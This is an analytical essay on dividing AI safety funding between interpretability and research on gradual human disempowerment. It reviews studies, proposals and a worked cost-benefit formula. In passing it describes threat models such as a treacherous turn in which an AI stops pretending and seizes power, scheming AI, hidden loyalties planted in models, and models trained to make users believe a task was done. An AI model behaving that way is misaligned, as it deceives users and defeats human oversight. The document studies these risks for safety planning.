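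The ratings are a little uncertain. Opus came within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. Small errors also matter because severe cases are so rare. If Opus wrongly rated 3 in every 10,000 harmless conversations as severe, those mistakes would account for about two fifths of the 0.076%.

The part of the study most relevant to slow risk used conversations on which people had submitted feedback. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential seemed to become more common in these conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, though the mix of people giving feedback may have changed. Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average, which fits Davidson's argument that mild misalignment could last because customers like it. The researchers also tested a model trained to prefer helpful, honest and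 harmless answers, and it didn't reliably favour the less disempowering ones.

The researchers acknowledge that their study is still some way from measuring gradual disempowerment. It examines individual conversations, while Kulveit and colleagues worry about institutions that stop needing people. A disability claimant could have accurate beliefs, clear values and an excellent appeal letter, and still have no influence over the benefits office.

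Its definition also leaves out many lost skills. Under it, drivers who rely on GPS don't count as disempowered just because they can't navigate by the stars. That seems reasonable for an individual, but a society may need some skills only if it wants to reverse a decision. The last person who knows how to train caseworkers might not miss that knowledge if they lost it, but their society might need it to go back to using human caseworkers.

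Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) credits the study to the company's alignment team, so some research on slow risk already comes from technical safety teams. A count of governance projects would miss this research. Outsiders would struggle to repeat the study because AI companies hold the conversation data.

### Learning from earlier losses of power

Douglas wants detailed studies of how power has moved between groups in the past. Suggested cases include Japan's Meiji Restoration, the East India Company's rule in India, the fairly bloodless decline of the British aristocracy, and Norway, which has oil wealth but hasn't become a rentier state. Other cases concern technologies such as the printing press and recommendation algorithms. Historians could do most of this work using only archives.

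Duvenaud's example of the English aristocracy is relevant to Davidson's claim that people who own capital would keep control after AI had taken over the work. Duvenaud points out that before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, yet most of the new wealth went to others. Those others were still people, so the example shows that an old elite can lose its position, not that owners as a whole can. Duvenaud calls himself an amateur in these subjects and hopes his attempts will provoke historians and economists into doing better.

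Douglas also wants research on what many economic models take for granted, such as property rights and money. A model that assumes people will keep their shares in AI companies can't show what would make a government seize those shares. Researchers could study when property rights have broken down and what made them last elsewhere.

Some policy proposals already rely heavily on history. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues for taxing AI use before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. It compares the future to Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most people in such countries live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money has paid for a comfortable life for many citizens without giving them much political power. A tax on AI that kept everyone comfortable might also leave them with little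 political power.

Another project uses old text to improve forecasts. The idea, as Duvenaud described it to Wiblin, is to train a language model only on text from before 1930, ask it about the 1940s, and compare its answers with what happened. Researchers could use the comparison to improve how they ask, then question a current model about 2035 in the same way. When nobody yet knows which statistic to track, such a model could answer open questions, like what a future newspaper headline might say.

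In April, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) presented a model of this kind in *Introducing talkie*. It has 13 billion weights and was trained only on text published before 1931. They measured how low a probability the model gave to the words in short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. This requires the model's output probabilities but no study of its activations.

Even if the method works well on the 1940s, it might not work on the 2030s, because the economy and the state needed people in every period on which researchers can test it.

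### Simulating societies of AI agents

There is no historical example of millions of AI systems working together, but researchers can run small-scale experiments. Duvenaud is enthusiastic about using language models to simulate villages and small economies in much finer detail than ordinary economic models allow. Douglas wants to know how ideas spread among AI agents and whether a group of them can escape an arrangement that is stable but bad for everyone.

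In a well-known 2024 experiment on a similar problem, Giorgio Piatti and colleagues had five AI agents share a simulated lake. The fish remaining each month doubled, up to a limit of 100 tons, so the agents could together catch 50 tons a month indefinitely. With most of the models tested, they caught too much and the fish ran out. Models have improved greatly since then, and newer ones might manage the lake well, but the experiment still shows how researchers can study a collective failure from behaviour alone.

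A 2025 report from the Cooperative AI Foundation sorts the failures of groups of AI systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. These categories help describe the loop between the benefits office, the bank and the landlord, which is a case of miscoordination. They are less useful for describing a society in which the AI systems cooperate perfectly and people no longer take part.

It is also unclear how much a simulation can reveal about real institutions. If simulated citizens protest when they lose their jobs, that may be because the training data describes protests, not because the simulated conditions would cause one. Duvenaud calls the present models "ridiculously oversimplified". Douglas thinks useful work now includes deciding which experiments would be informative and building software that makes them easy to run.

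### Where model internals come in

One item on Douglas's list is close to interpretability. Language models learn to imitate people who have goals, and researchers don't understand how the models go from that to pursuing goals of their own. Douglas says there has been plenty of good conceptual work on this, but comparatively little that connects those ideas to rigorous empirical or mechanistic studies. Understanding the transition would probably help with many threat models, from scheming AI to gradual disempowerment.

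A mechanistic study might look for a representation of a goal in a model's activations, change it by steering, and see whether the model's plans change across unrelated tasks. If they did, that would suggest one goal was driving all of them, whereas unchanged plans might mean the model was imitating a different sort of person in each task. In a society that relied on such models, this difference could affect whether their influence pushed in one direction or in many.

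A funder who followed Douglas's whole list would pay for some work on model internals, alongside history, economics and political science, so it is hard to treat the two kinds of research as simple rivals.

Other items are much further from any experiment. Douglas describes the aim of civilisation-scale alignment as a "friendly Leviathan", a system of institutions that is neither too strong nor absent. Giving individuals more power may not be enough, because institutions also shape what individuals want. Healthy democracies have constitutions and courts, but they also have citizens who want those institutions, and people sometimes vote against their own long-term interests.

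Douglas hopes for a new branch of game theory that could describe agents made up of other agents, such as a state made up of parties, companies and voters. A good theory might explain why the US constitution has kept power from concentrating. Nobody has one yet, and Douglas's best guess is that people will have to wait for aligned AI to develop it. Greenblatt gives the subject low priority for a similar reason, but Douglas thinks people should try in the meantime. Douglas also worries that a successful theory could set off a scramble for power.

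### Limits on AI and help for people

Governments could try to slow the loss of human influence directly. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of important decisions, restricting AI ownership of assets, and taxing AI revenue to support human participation. They regard most such limits as stopgaps. Each limit reduces the value that AI could produce, and the larger the reduction, the stronger the incentive to get around the limit.

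Douglas similarly thinks that red tape is basically doomed in the long term but crucial in the short term. The research problem is to find rules that are clear enough to enforce but hard to satisfy only on paper. A rule that a human must approve every refusal is easy to enforce, but 20 officials could satisfy it by clicking a button all day. Designing better rules rarely requires knowledge of model internals, though checking compliance with a rule about what a model may consider would sometimes require it.

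Kulveit and colleagues suggest strengthening people's influence through faster and more representative democratic processes, better forecasting, and AI delegates that act for individuals. They also want AI systems or their outputs to be understandable enough that people can still navigate law, science and official procedures on their own. Interpretability could contribute to that, but so could measures that don't involve studying AI, such as requiring laws to be short.

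Douglas would also like developers to build AI that complements people. One step would be to create tests that score a person and an AI working together, giving companies something to compete on besides what AI can do alone. Such tests are expensive because they need human participants. AI that complements people is also harder to train, because it is easier to teach a model to make users think it has done what they want than to teach it to ask a question at the right moment.

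Greenblatt doubts that this would help much. Companies already have huge incentives to make people working with AI more productive, and he thinks the same advances would speed up AI that works alone. In the comments on the list, Douglas replied that the period when people and AI together outperform AI alone is especially valuable, so even a modest extension would be worthwhile. Neither estimated how long that period might last. Tracking whether adding a person still improves the result on each task could give an early answer.

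### Letting outsiders retrain the models

In *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, Greenblatt's first choice is to require AI companies to let third parties customise their models and try to align them differently. Many organisations could then compete to offer the version most loyal to its user. Outside inspectors would check that companies gave real access, or companies would give their weights to secure third parties that provided it.

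Greenblatt's proposal would let third parties do much more than write instructions for a chatbot. They could retrain all of a model's weights, choose exactly which outputs to reward, and attach probes. He would also allow steering, though he doesn't consider it the best available method for ordinary purposes. The proposal therefore depends on access to internals, but a company could use that access to retrain a model without understanding how it works.

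He compares the idea to rules that make telephone companies open their networks to competitors, and to Chromium, the software that many web browsers share. At the benefits office, the state could buy the underlying model from one company and have another train it, while a charity could train its own version to represent claimants.

Greenblatt prefers controlled access to the alternatives because he expects it to bring more benefit relative to its difficulty. Publishing the weights of every powerful model would also spread power, but he thinks it would be hard to make companies do this, and dangerous because anyone could remove the safeguards. With controlled access, companies could earn roughly as much as before and keep protections against uses such as making biological weapons. Those protections would have to be narrow, or companies could use their terms of service to regain control.

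His other main proposals are to build AI advisers aligned with individuals, which the retrained models could become, and to raise public awareness through transparency, demonstrations and frequent model releases. Frequent releases would also narrow the gap between the models companies use internally and the ones everybody else can buy. He thinks redistribution and protecting democracy are worthwhile, but that working on them now would achieve less. He makes these suggestions for people who worry about gradual disempowerment, and they are not his own priority.

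One commenter couldn't see how access to retraining would help, because companies already train their models to be helpful and most people have little personal data that a model couldn't read in a conversation. The commenter added that it wouldn't stop companies from keeping their best models to themselves. Another replied that competition among the third parties could at least reduce the AI companies' profits, and so their power, and that the public could safely use models too dangerous to publish. A co-author of *The Intelligence Curse*, the essays that gave Greenblatt's post its title, welcomed the idea and wasn't sure he had heard it before.

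Nobody has tried the proposal at scale, and a trial would have to test whether a third party could detect a loyalty that the original developer had hidden in the model. If retraining left the loyalty intact, users would be choosing among advisers that all shared the same bias. Greenblatt notes that David Bau and others are already building a related system, the National Deep Inference Fabric, which gives outside researchers access to the internals of large models. Its main purpose is interpretability research.

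## How to divide a budget between the two

System-level research gets far less money than model-level research, but a small share doesn't prove neglect. The value of the next dollar depends on how likely each threat is, how much the work can reduce it, and how much money the work already gets. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Benjamin Todd chooses among the world's problems in much the same way, recommending those that are big, solvable and neglected because an extra person can have the greatest impact there.

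The number of people in each field is only one consideration in dividing the budget. About 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, while for many other risks the number is in the tens, according to 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*. Someone who joins a field of 30 people might find an important project that nobody has started, or might find that nobody knows how to start one.

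### A worked example

Suppose that model-level work already gets 100 units of money and system-level work gets 5. Let the benefit of each be

*a* · ln(1 + *m*/10)

where *m* is the money it gets and *a* is its tractability, or how much risk a given effort removes. The logarithm rises steeply at first and then flattens, because funders tend to pay for the best projects first. One more unit of money adds about *a*/(10 + *m*). It therefore adds *a*/10 in a field with no money and *a*/110 in a field with 100 units, which is 11 times less.

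We also multiply the benefit by the probability that the threat is real. Suppose abrupt takeover and slow disempowerment each have a probability of 0.5, and each kind of work reduces only one of them. The next unit is then worth 0.5*a*/110 in model-level work and 0.5*a*/15 in system-level work, with a different *a* for each. These are equal when model-level work is 110/15, or about 7.3, times as tractable as system-level work. Below that ratio, the next unit should go to system-level work.

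If model-level work were eight times as tractable as system-level work, the next unit of funding should still go to model-level work, even though system-level work would have less than 5% of the money. If model-level work were only six times as tractable, the next unit should go to system-level work.

Now suppose model-level work also reduces slow risk, by 30% as much as it reduces abrupt risk. Its weight rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65. This has the same effect as raising the tractability ratio from 6 to 7.8, which is above 7.3, so the answer reverses.

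| | Model-level work | System-level work |
|---|---|---|
| Money it already gets | 100 | 5 |
| Tractability | 6 | 1 |
| Value of the next unit, if each reduces only one threat | 0.5 × 6/110 = 0.027 | 0.5 × 1/15 = 0.033 |
| Value of the next unit, with a 30% spillover | 0.65 × 6/110 = 0.035 | 0.033 |

Even when the next unit should go to system-level work, the best overall split may be close to the existing one. At a ratio of 6 and with no spillover, the total benefit is highest when system-level work gets 7.9 of the 105 units. A funder who controlled the whole budget should then move only about 3 units, which would cut model-level work by 3% and increase system-level work by more than half. If 20 new units arrived, system-level work should get 5.7 of them and model-level work the rest, so neither budget would have to shrink. A large transfer is justified only at a much lower ratio. For example,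 if the two kinds of work were equally tractable, each should get half the money.

### How the prerequisite claim enters the calculation

In this example, the claim that overseers must understand AI models before they can oversee institutions is a claim about the size of the spillover. At a tractability ratio of 6, model-level work becomes the better use of money once the spillover passes 22%, because 6 × 1.22 is about 7.3, the break-even ratio. At a ratio of 3, even a 100% spillover wouldn't be enough, while at a ratio of 8, no spillover is needed. Whether overseers must understand models first therefore matters most to funders who already think model-level work is roughly four to seven times as tractable.

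A funder can estimate the spillover by considering each way the benefits office could go wrong. Suppose that, relative to its effectiveness against abrupt takeover, model-level work is 60% as effective when a model hides its aims, 40% when the model is slightly misaligned, and 10% both when an obedient model carries out a harmful policy and when reasonable models interact badly. If all four cases are equally likely, the average is 30%. If the last two account for 80% of the risk and the first two split the rest equally, the average falls to 18%, and the next unit of funding should go to system-level work again. So two funders could agree about what interpretability can do in each case and still divide the budget differently, because they expect different kinds of slow catastrophe.

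System-level work can have spillovers too, since better institutions might help governments respond to an abrupt takeover. If its spillover were also 30%, the two would cancel out in this example. The spillover from model-level work could even be negative if inspecting models mainly persuaded more offices to automate.

At least some system-level work doesn't have to wait until we understand models. If all of it did, adding the two benefits together in the formula would be wrong.

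### Limits of the example

All of these numbers are invented, and the answer depends heavily on the 10 in the formula, which sets how quickly returns fall. If it were 1, model-level work would have to be about 17 times as tractable to deserve the next unit, and if it were 50, 2.7 times as tractable. A funder who thinks many excellent interpretability projects are still unfunded should use a larger number. The right number may also differ between the two fields.

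The formula also makes the first unit of money the most useful. That may be wrong for a field in which a few researchers can't achieve much until they have colleagues, data and an agreed set of questions. In such a field, the return on each extra unit might rise before it falls.

Finally, the example treats the two threats as separate, but gradual disempowerment could end in a faster takeover, as Duvenaud expects. Either kind of work might then prevent the same catastrophe, so adding up the benefits of both would count some of them twice.

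### How likely the threats are

People who have thought hard about both threats disagree widely about how likely they are. A commenter on the Alignment Forum, discussing the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, put about 40% on something like gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration of power and loss of democracy, and about 10% on a direct takeover by scheming AI after developers had taken precautions. Davidson guessed that a catastrophe from misalignment was about ten times as likely as the disempowerment of all humans despite solved alignment. The table shows how much more tractable model-level work would have to be under each view to deserve the next dollar.

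| Relative likelihood | No spillover | 30% spillover |
|---|---|---|
| Both threats equally likely | 7.3 times | 5.6 times |
| Slow risk four times as likely | 29 times | 13 times |
| Slow risk a tenth as likely | 0.73 times | 0.71 times |

On Davidson's odds, system-level work would deserve the next unit of funding only if it were the more tractable of the two, even though it has a twentieth of the money. But the commenter's 40% includes a few people taking nearly all the power, which Davidson treated as a separate and much more likely danger. A study of how governments treat citizens whose work they no longer need could help with both dangers, so a funder who cares about both should not use Davidson's lower figure alone. In the forum post *new 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, the profile's author lists the relative importance of power grabs and gradual dynamics among the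 things people need to understand better.

Probabilities also depend on what counts as a catastrophe. In the interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud gave a 70% to 80% chance that almost everything he values will have been destroyed by 2100. Wiblin had asked him to divide the risk between acute and gradual disempowerment, but Duvenaud gave only a total. He expects competition to replace people with beings that care about little besides growth. He said his estimate would be only 5% or 10% if he thought a future shaped by such competition was valuable in itself. Two donors with identical forecasts could therefore assign very different probabilities to catastrophe.

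### Whether the field could use more money

In early 2025, a reader on LessWrong asked how to divide work between gradual disempowerment and the "treacherous turn", in which an AI system that has behaved well stops pretending and seizes power. Duvenaud didn't suggest a split in his reply, but he thought the treacherous turn was still underfunded in absolute terms and called gradual disempowerment "much less shovel-ready as a discipline".

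The concession is notable because it comes from a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, who has more reason than most to want money for the subject. But it doesn't show that model-level work should get the next dollar. Both fields could deserve more money, at the expense of things unrelated to AI. And "less shovel-ready" describes how much a field could do with money now, which can change.

Duvenaud also suggested that the choice might not matter much, partly because the two kinds of work may need different skills. If few people can do both, moving researchers from one to the other would achieve little, though a donor still has to decide whom to pay. He added that gradual disempowerment might be part of the alignment problem or an extension of it. At some point, AI systems aligned to a person or an organisation would start working on the problem on their behalf.

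That would be a large spillover, but Duvenaud isn't sure it would happen. He thinks it depends on whether collective action problems get easier or harder as everybody gets smarter together. He imagines several local governments in an arms race, each with highly capable AI diplomats. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race. They might instead compete to make binding threats first, and the weaker governments might reject a complicated deal for fear of losing power later. If the diplomats would probably succeed, making AI trustworthy also deals with much of the slow risk; otherwise, even perfect alignment leaves a great deal to do.

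The same reader also argued against starting early, but was unsure of the argument. If millions of people won't be able to stop the problem when they can see it, a tiny group has even less chance before it is visible. For comparison, the reader imagined a few people in 1990 who foresaw fake news and the weakening of democracies around 2020, and had $100 million a year and a mediocre reputation. They would probably not have prevented either. But they could have collected data on what people believed and whom they trusted before social media existed. Later researchers lacked such data. The comparison is therefore a better argument against grand early solutions than against early research.

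By August 2025, Duvenaud was putting more emphasis on the gap. He told Wiblin that ordinary research on loss of control was still "massively underinvested in", but that the question of how to align a whole civilisation was even more so in relative terms, and "way harder to make progress on". He also thought it was less neglected in one sense, because nobody opposes better institutions and many people already work on them. But he thinks people have neglected designing institutions with the help of language models and on the assumption that machines will eventually compete with people at everything. He complained that most economists still assume AI will complement human workers.

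Duvenaud saw a similar gap inside AI companies. He wrote that over two years he had asked many people at the major labs, including founders, what a good future after AGI would look like, and almost none had thought about it in much detail. The closest thing to a plan he found was a checklist by Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, which he said barely covered power, the state and the role of people. This is one person's experience, but he was well placed to ask because he had led a team at Anthropic.

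### Disagreement at Forethought

Staff at Forethought, a small research group that studies how society should prepare for very advanced AI, have disagreed about this. When the group launched in early 2025, somebody asked whether plans to avoid gradual disempowerment were within its scope. A team member answered that they definitely were, but that opinions varied on how valuable the work was. Davidson, one of the group's founders, and another colleague were pretty worried about such scenarios. The team member was less convinced, for reasons that roughly match the inputs in the example. The team member thought people would probably foresee the bad scenarios and stop them, especially with help from advanced AI, which lowers the probability. The likelier scenarios seemed more strange than terrible, which lowers the stakes. The bad outcomes also seemed particularly hard to avoid, which lowers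 tractability.

The questioner replied that foreseeing these scenarios might not be enough, because they result from social dilemmas, in which everyone acts sensibly but the outcome is bad for all. The questioner also objected to assuming that other people will deal with a problem if it is real. Both agreed that the work was difficult, but the questioner said it was currently neglected, might need a lot of work to become tractable, and was important enough to justify that work. They disagreed partly about whether to judge the work by how tractable it is today.

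In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, his notes from that August, Davidson is less supportive of early work than his colleague's description might suggest. He thinks much of it can wait and warns that some of it could do harm. He argues that people can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that it could be a grave mistake not to hand control to AI that was truly aligned and better at the job. On this view, a grant to keep caseworkers deciding disability claims might do harm if the AI would treat claimants better. A grant to measure how claimants are treated would be useful whether or not the AI would treat them better.

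In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, Will MacAskill, another of Forethought's founders, includes gradual disempowerment in an illustrative list of possible priorities, along with the preservation of democracy, AI-driven persuasion and human coups assisted by AI. Somebody who works on several of these topics warned in reply that adding many people with the same utilitarian outlook could warp the discussion, even if each of them was reasonable. The first large funder in a young field can cause a similar problem by deciding which questions everyone works on.

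Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* (2026) gives some reason to think there is work to fund. It describes many neglected and fairly concrete projects, but not all of them are system-level work. One is an independent organisation that would test AI models for traits such as honesty in reasoning and willingness to refuse when appropriate, and hold developers to their own published standards. That would be useful model-level work, and it could begin without examining any model's internals. A long list of projects outside alignment therefore doesn't show that research on slow risk could absorb a large budget.

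In its profile of the threat that Kulveit and colleagues describe, 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain how likely the various scenarios are and that the best interventions are unclear. It guesses that more research is the best way to help, and suggests that people with backgrounds in history, economics, sociology and political science may be particularly useful. This is a good argument for paying some researchers, but a weak one for spending hundreds of millions of dollars on solutions.

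### Why interpretability is so popular

Interpretability's large share of the field is some evidence that the work is tractable if people choose it because it makes steady progress, but much weaker evidence if they choose it because it is convenient.

plex (2024), in *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, argues for a version of the second explanation. The space race took 4.4% of the American federal budget at its peak. The pseudonymous author was surprised by this until a friend pointed out that landing a rocket at a chosen spot on the Moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. Similarly, looking inside a neural network can help a company find where the model is inefficient and build a better one. Researchers can believe they are saving the world while companies encourage the research for commercial reasons. plex adds that people copy those who seem to be doing well,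 and that interpretability researchers have visible advantages such as good salaries and a growing community.

Commenters on the post found weaknesses in both halves of the comparison. One noted that less than half of the Apollo budget went on launch vehicles, and that NASA tended to modify military rockets rather than the military modifying NASA's. Another knew of no major advance in AI capabilities that wouldn't have happened without interpretability. This commenter thought interpretability's lack of usefulness for capabilities might even have counted against it, because company leaders found it much less appealing than reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that makes chatbots more helpful and therefore easier to sell.

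The same commenter's simpler explanation was that interpretability offers well-defined projects, visible progress and fast feedback, while most research that might help align far more capable systems is "utterly soul grinding". Someone who had spoken to many newcomers agreed that interpretability projects were cleaner, easier to understand and less strange to an academic.

Others thought interpretability was convenient mainly because it helps people's careers. It teaches ordinary machine learning engineering skills, so people can take a well-paid job elsewhere if safety research doesn't work out. Companies also know how to judge such work, so they can more easily support internships and mentoring. A sceptic accepted that newcomers might choose interpretability partly for the skills, but doubted that companies funded it to train future product engineers. In a later review of the post, plex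 still defended the claim that interpretability could boost capabilities and was insufficient by itself, but acknowledged that the commenters had raised other explanations. plex had said in the discussion that it would be easy to accept clean, accessible projects as the main cause.

On the available evidence, researchers seem to have chosen the subject more for its clear problems and fast feedback than for a direct commercial motive. A plan to profit from better models wouldn't explain why so many academics chose it. Career incentives explain their choice better, since doctoral students also need publishable results and a job afterwards.

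Fast feedback is still only partial evidence of tractability. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth compares the field to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. He thinks most safety researchers choose problems because they are easy rather than because solving them might be necessary for humanity's survival. Google DeepMind's work on sparse autoencoders had this problem, since the quick feedback measured reconstruction rather than usefulness. In a related discussion, however, one critic of such habits made a partial exception for interpretability, which they thought might be on track to handle the core problems of alignment if it had about ten times more time than seemed likely.

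In the example, tractability should mean how much catastrophic risk a unit of money removes. A probe that beats a text filter within a month is a fast result, but it removes risk only if a company uses it where it matters. System-level research has the same problem, since a popular index of human influence could be easy to publish but hard to use.

If companies want interpretability for commercial reasons, donations may partly replace money they would have spent themselves. If each donated unit leads them to spend a quarter of a unit less, it adds only three quarters of a unit of research, and the ratio in the example falls from 7.8 to 5.85. The next donated unit should then go to system-level work again. If companies instead spend more when outsiders make discoveries they can use, the ratio rises.

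### Paying to make the field ready

Tractability is fixed in the example, but early funding can change it. Suppose model-level work is ten times as tractable as system-level work, so the next unit should clearly go to model-level work. A funder could spend 3 units on training an economist in machine learning, building a shared dataset on benefits decisions, and holding a workshop to agree on what to measure. Assume this doubles the tractability of system-level work.

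With *a* = 10 and no spillover, 3 more units of model-level work would be worth 0.5 × 10 × ln(113/110), or about 0.13. Doubling the tractability of the system-level work that already gets 5 units would be worth 0.5 × ln(1.5), or about 0.20. So the preparation would be the better use of the money even if system-level work never got another unit. It would also halve the tractability ratio to 5, so the next unit should then go to system-level work.

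Preparation might fail. If the doubling lasted a year, preparation would need about a two-thirds chance of success to match the 3 units of model-level work. If it lasted two years, with 5 units of system-level work in each, a one-in-three chance would be about enough. These figures leave out any lasting benefits from the extra model-level work, so they favor preparation. But they show why a funder can accept Duvenaud's description of the field as less ready and still see a reason to fund it now.

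Preparation is also fairly cheap to test. A funder could pay two teams to independently measure citizens' influence over the same agency and see whether their results agreed. It could also ask historians and economists to propose studies before deciding how large a programme to create. If good researchers from those fields spent two years on the problem with adequate pay and still couldn't find a question they thought they could answer, that would be much better evidence against a larger budget than the field's present size is.
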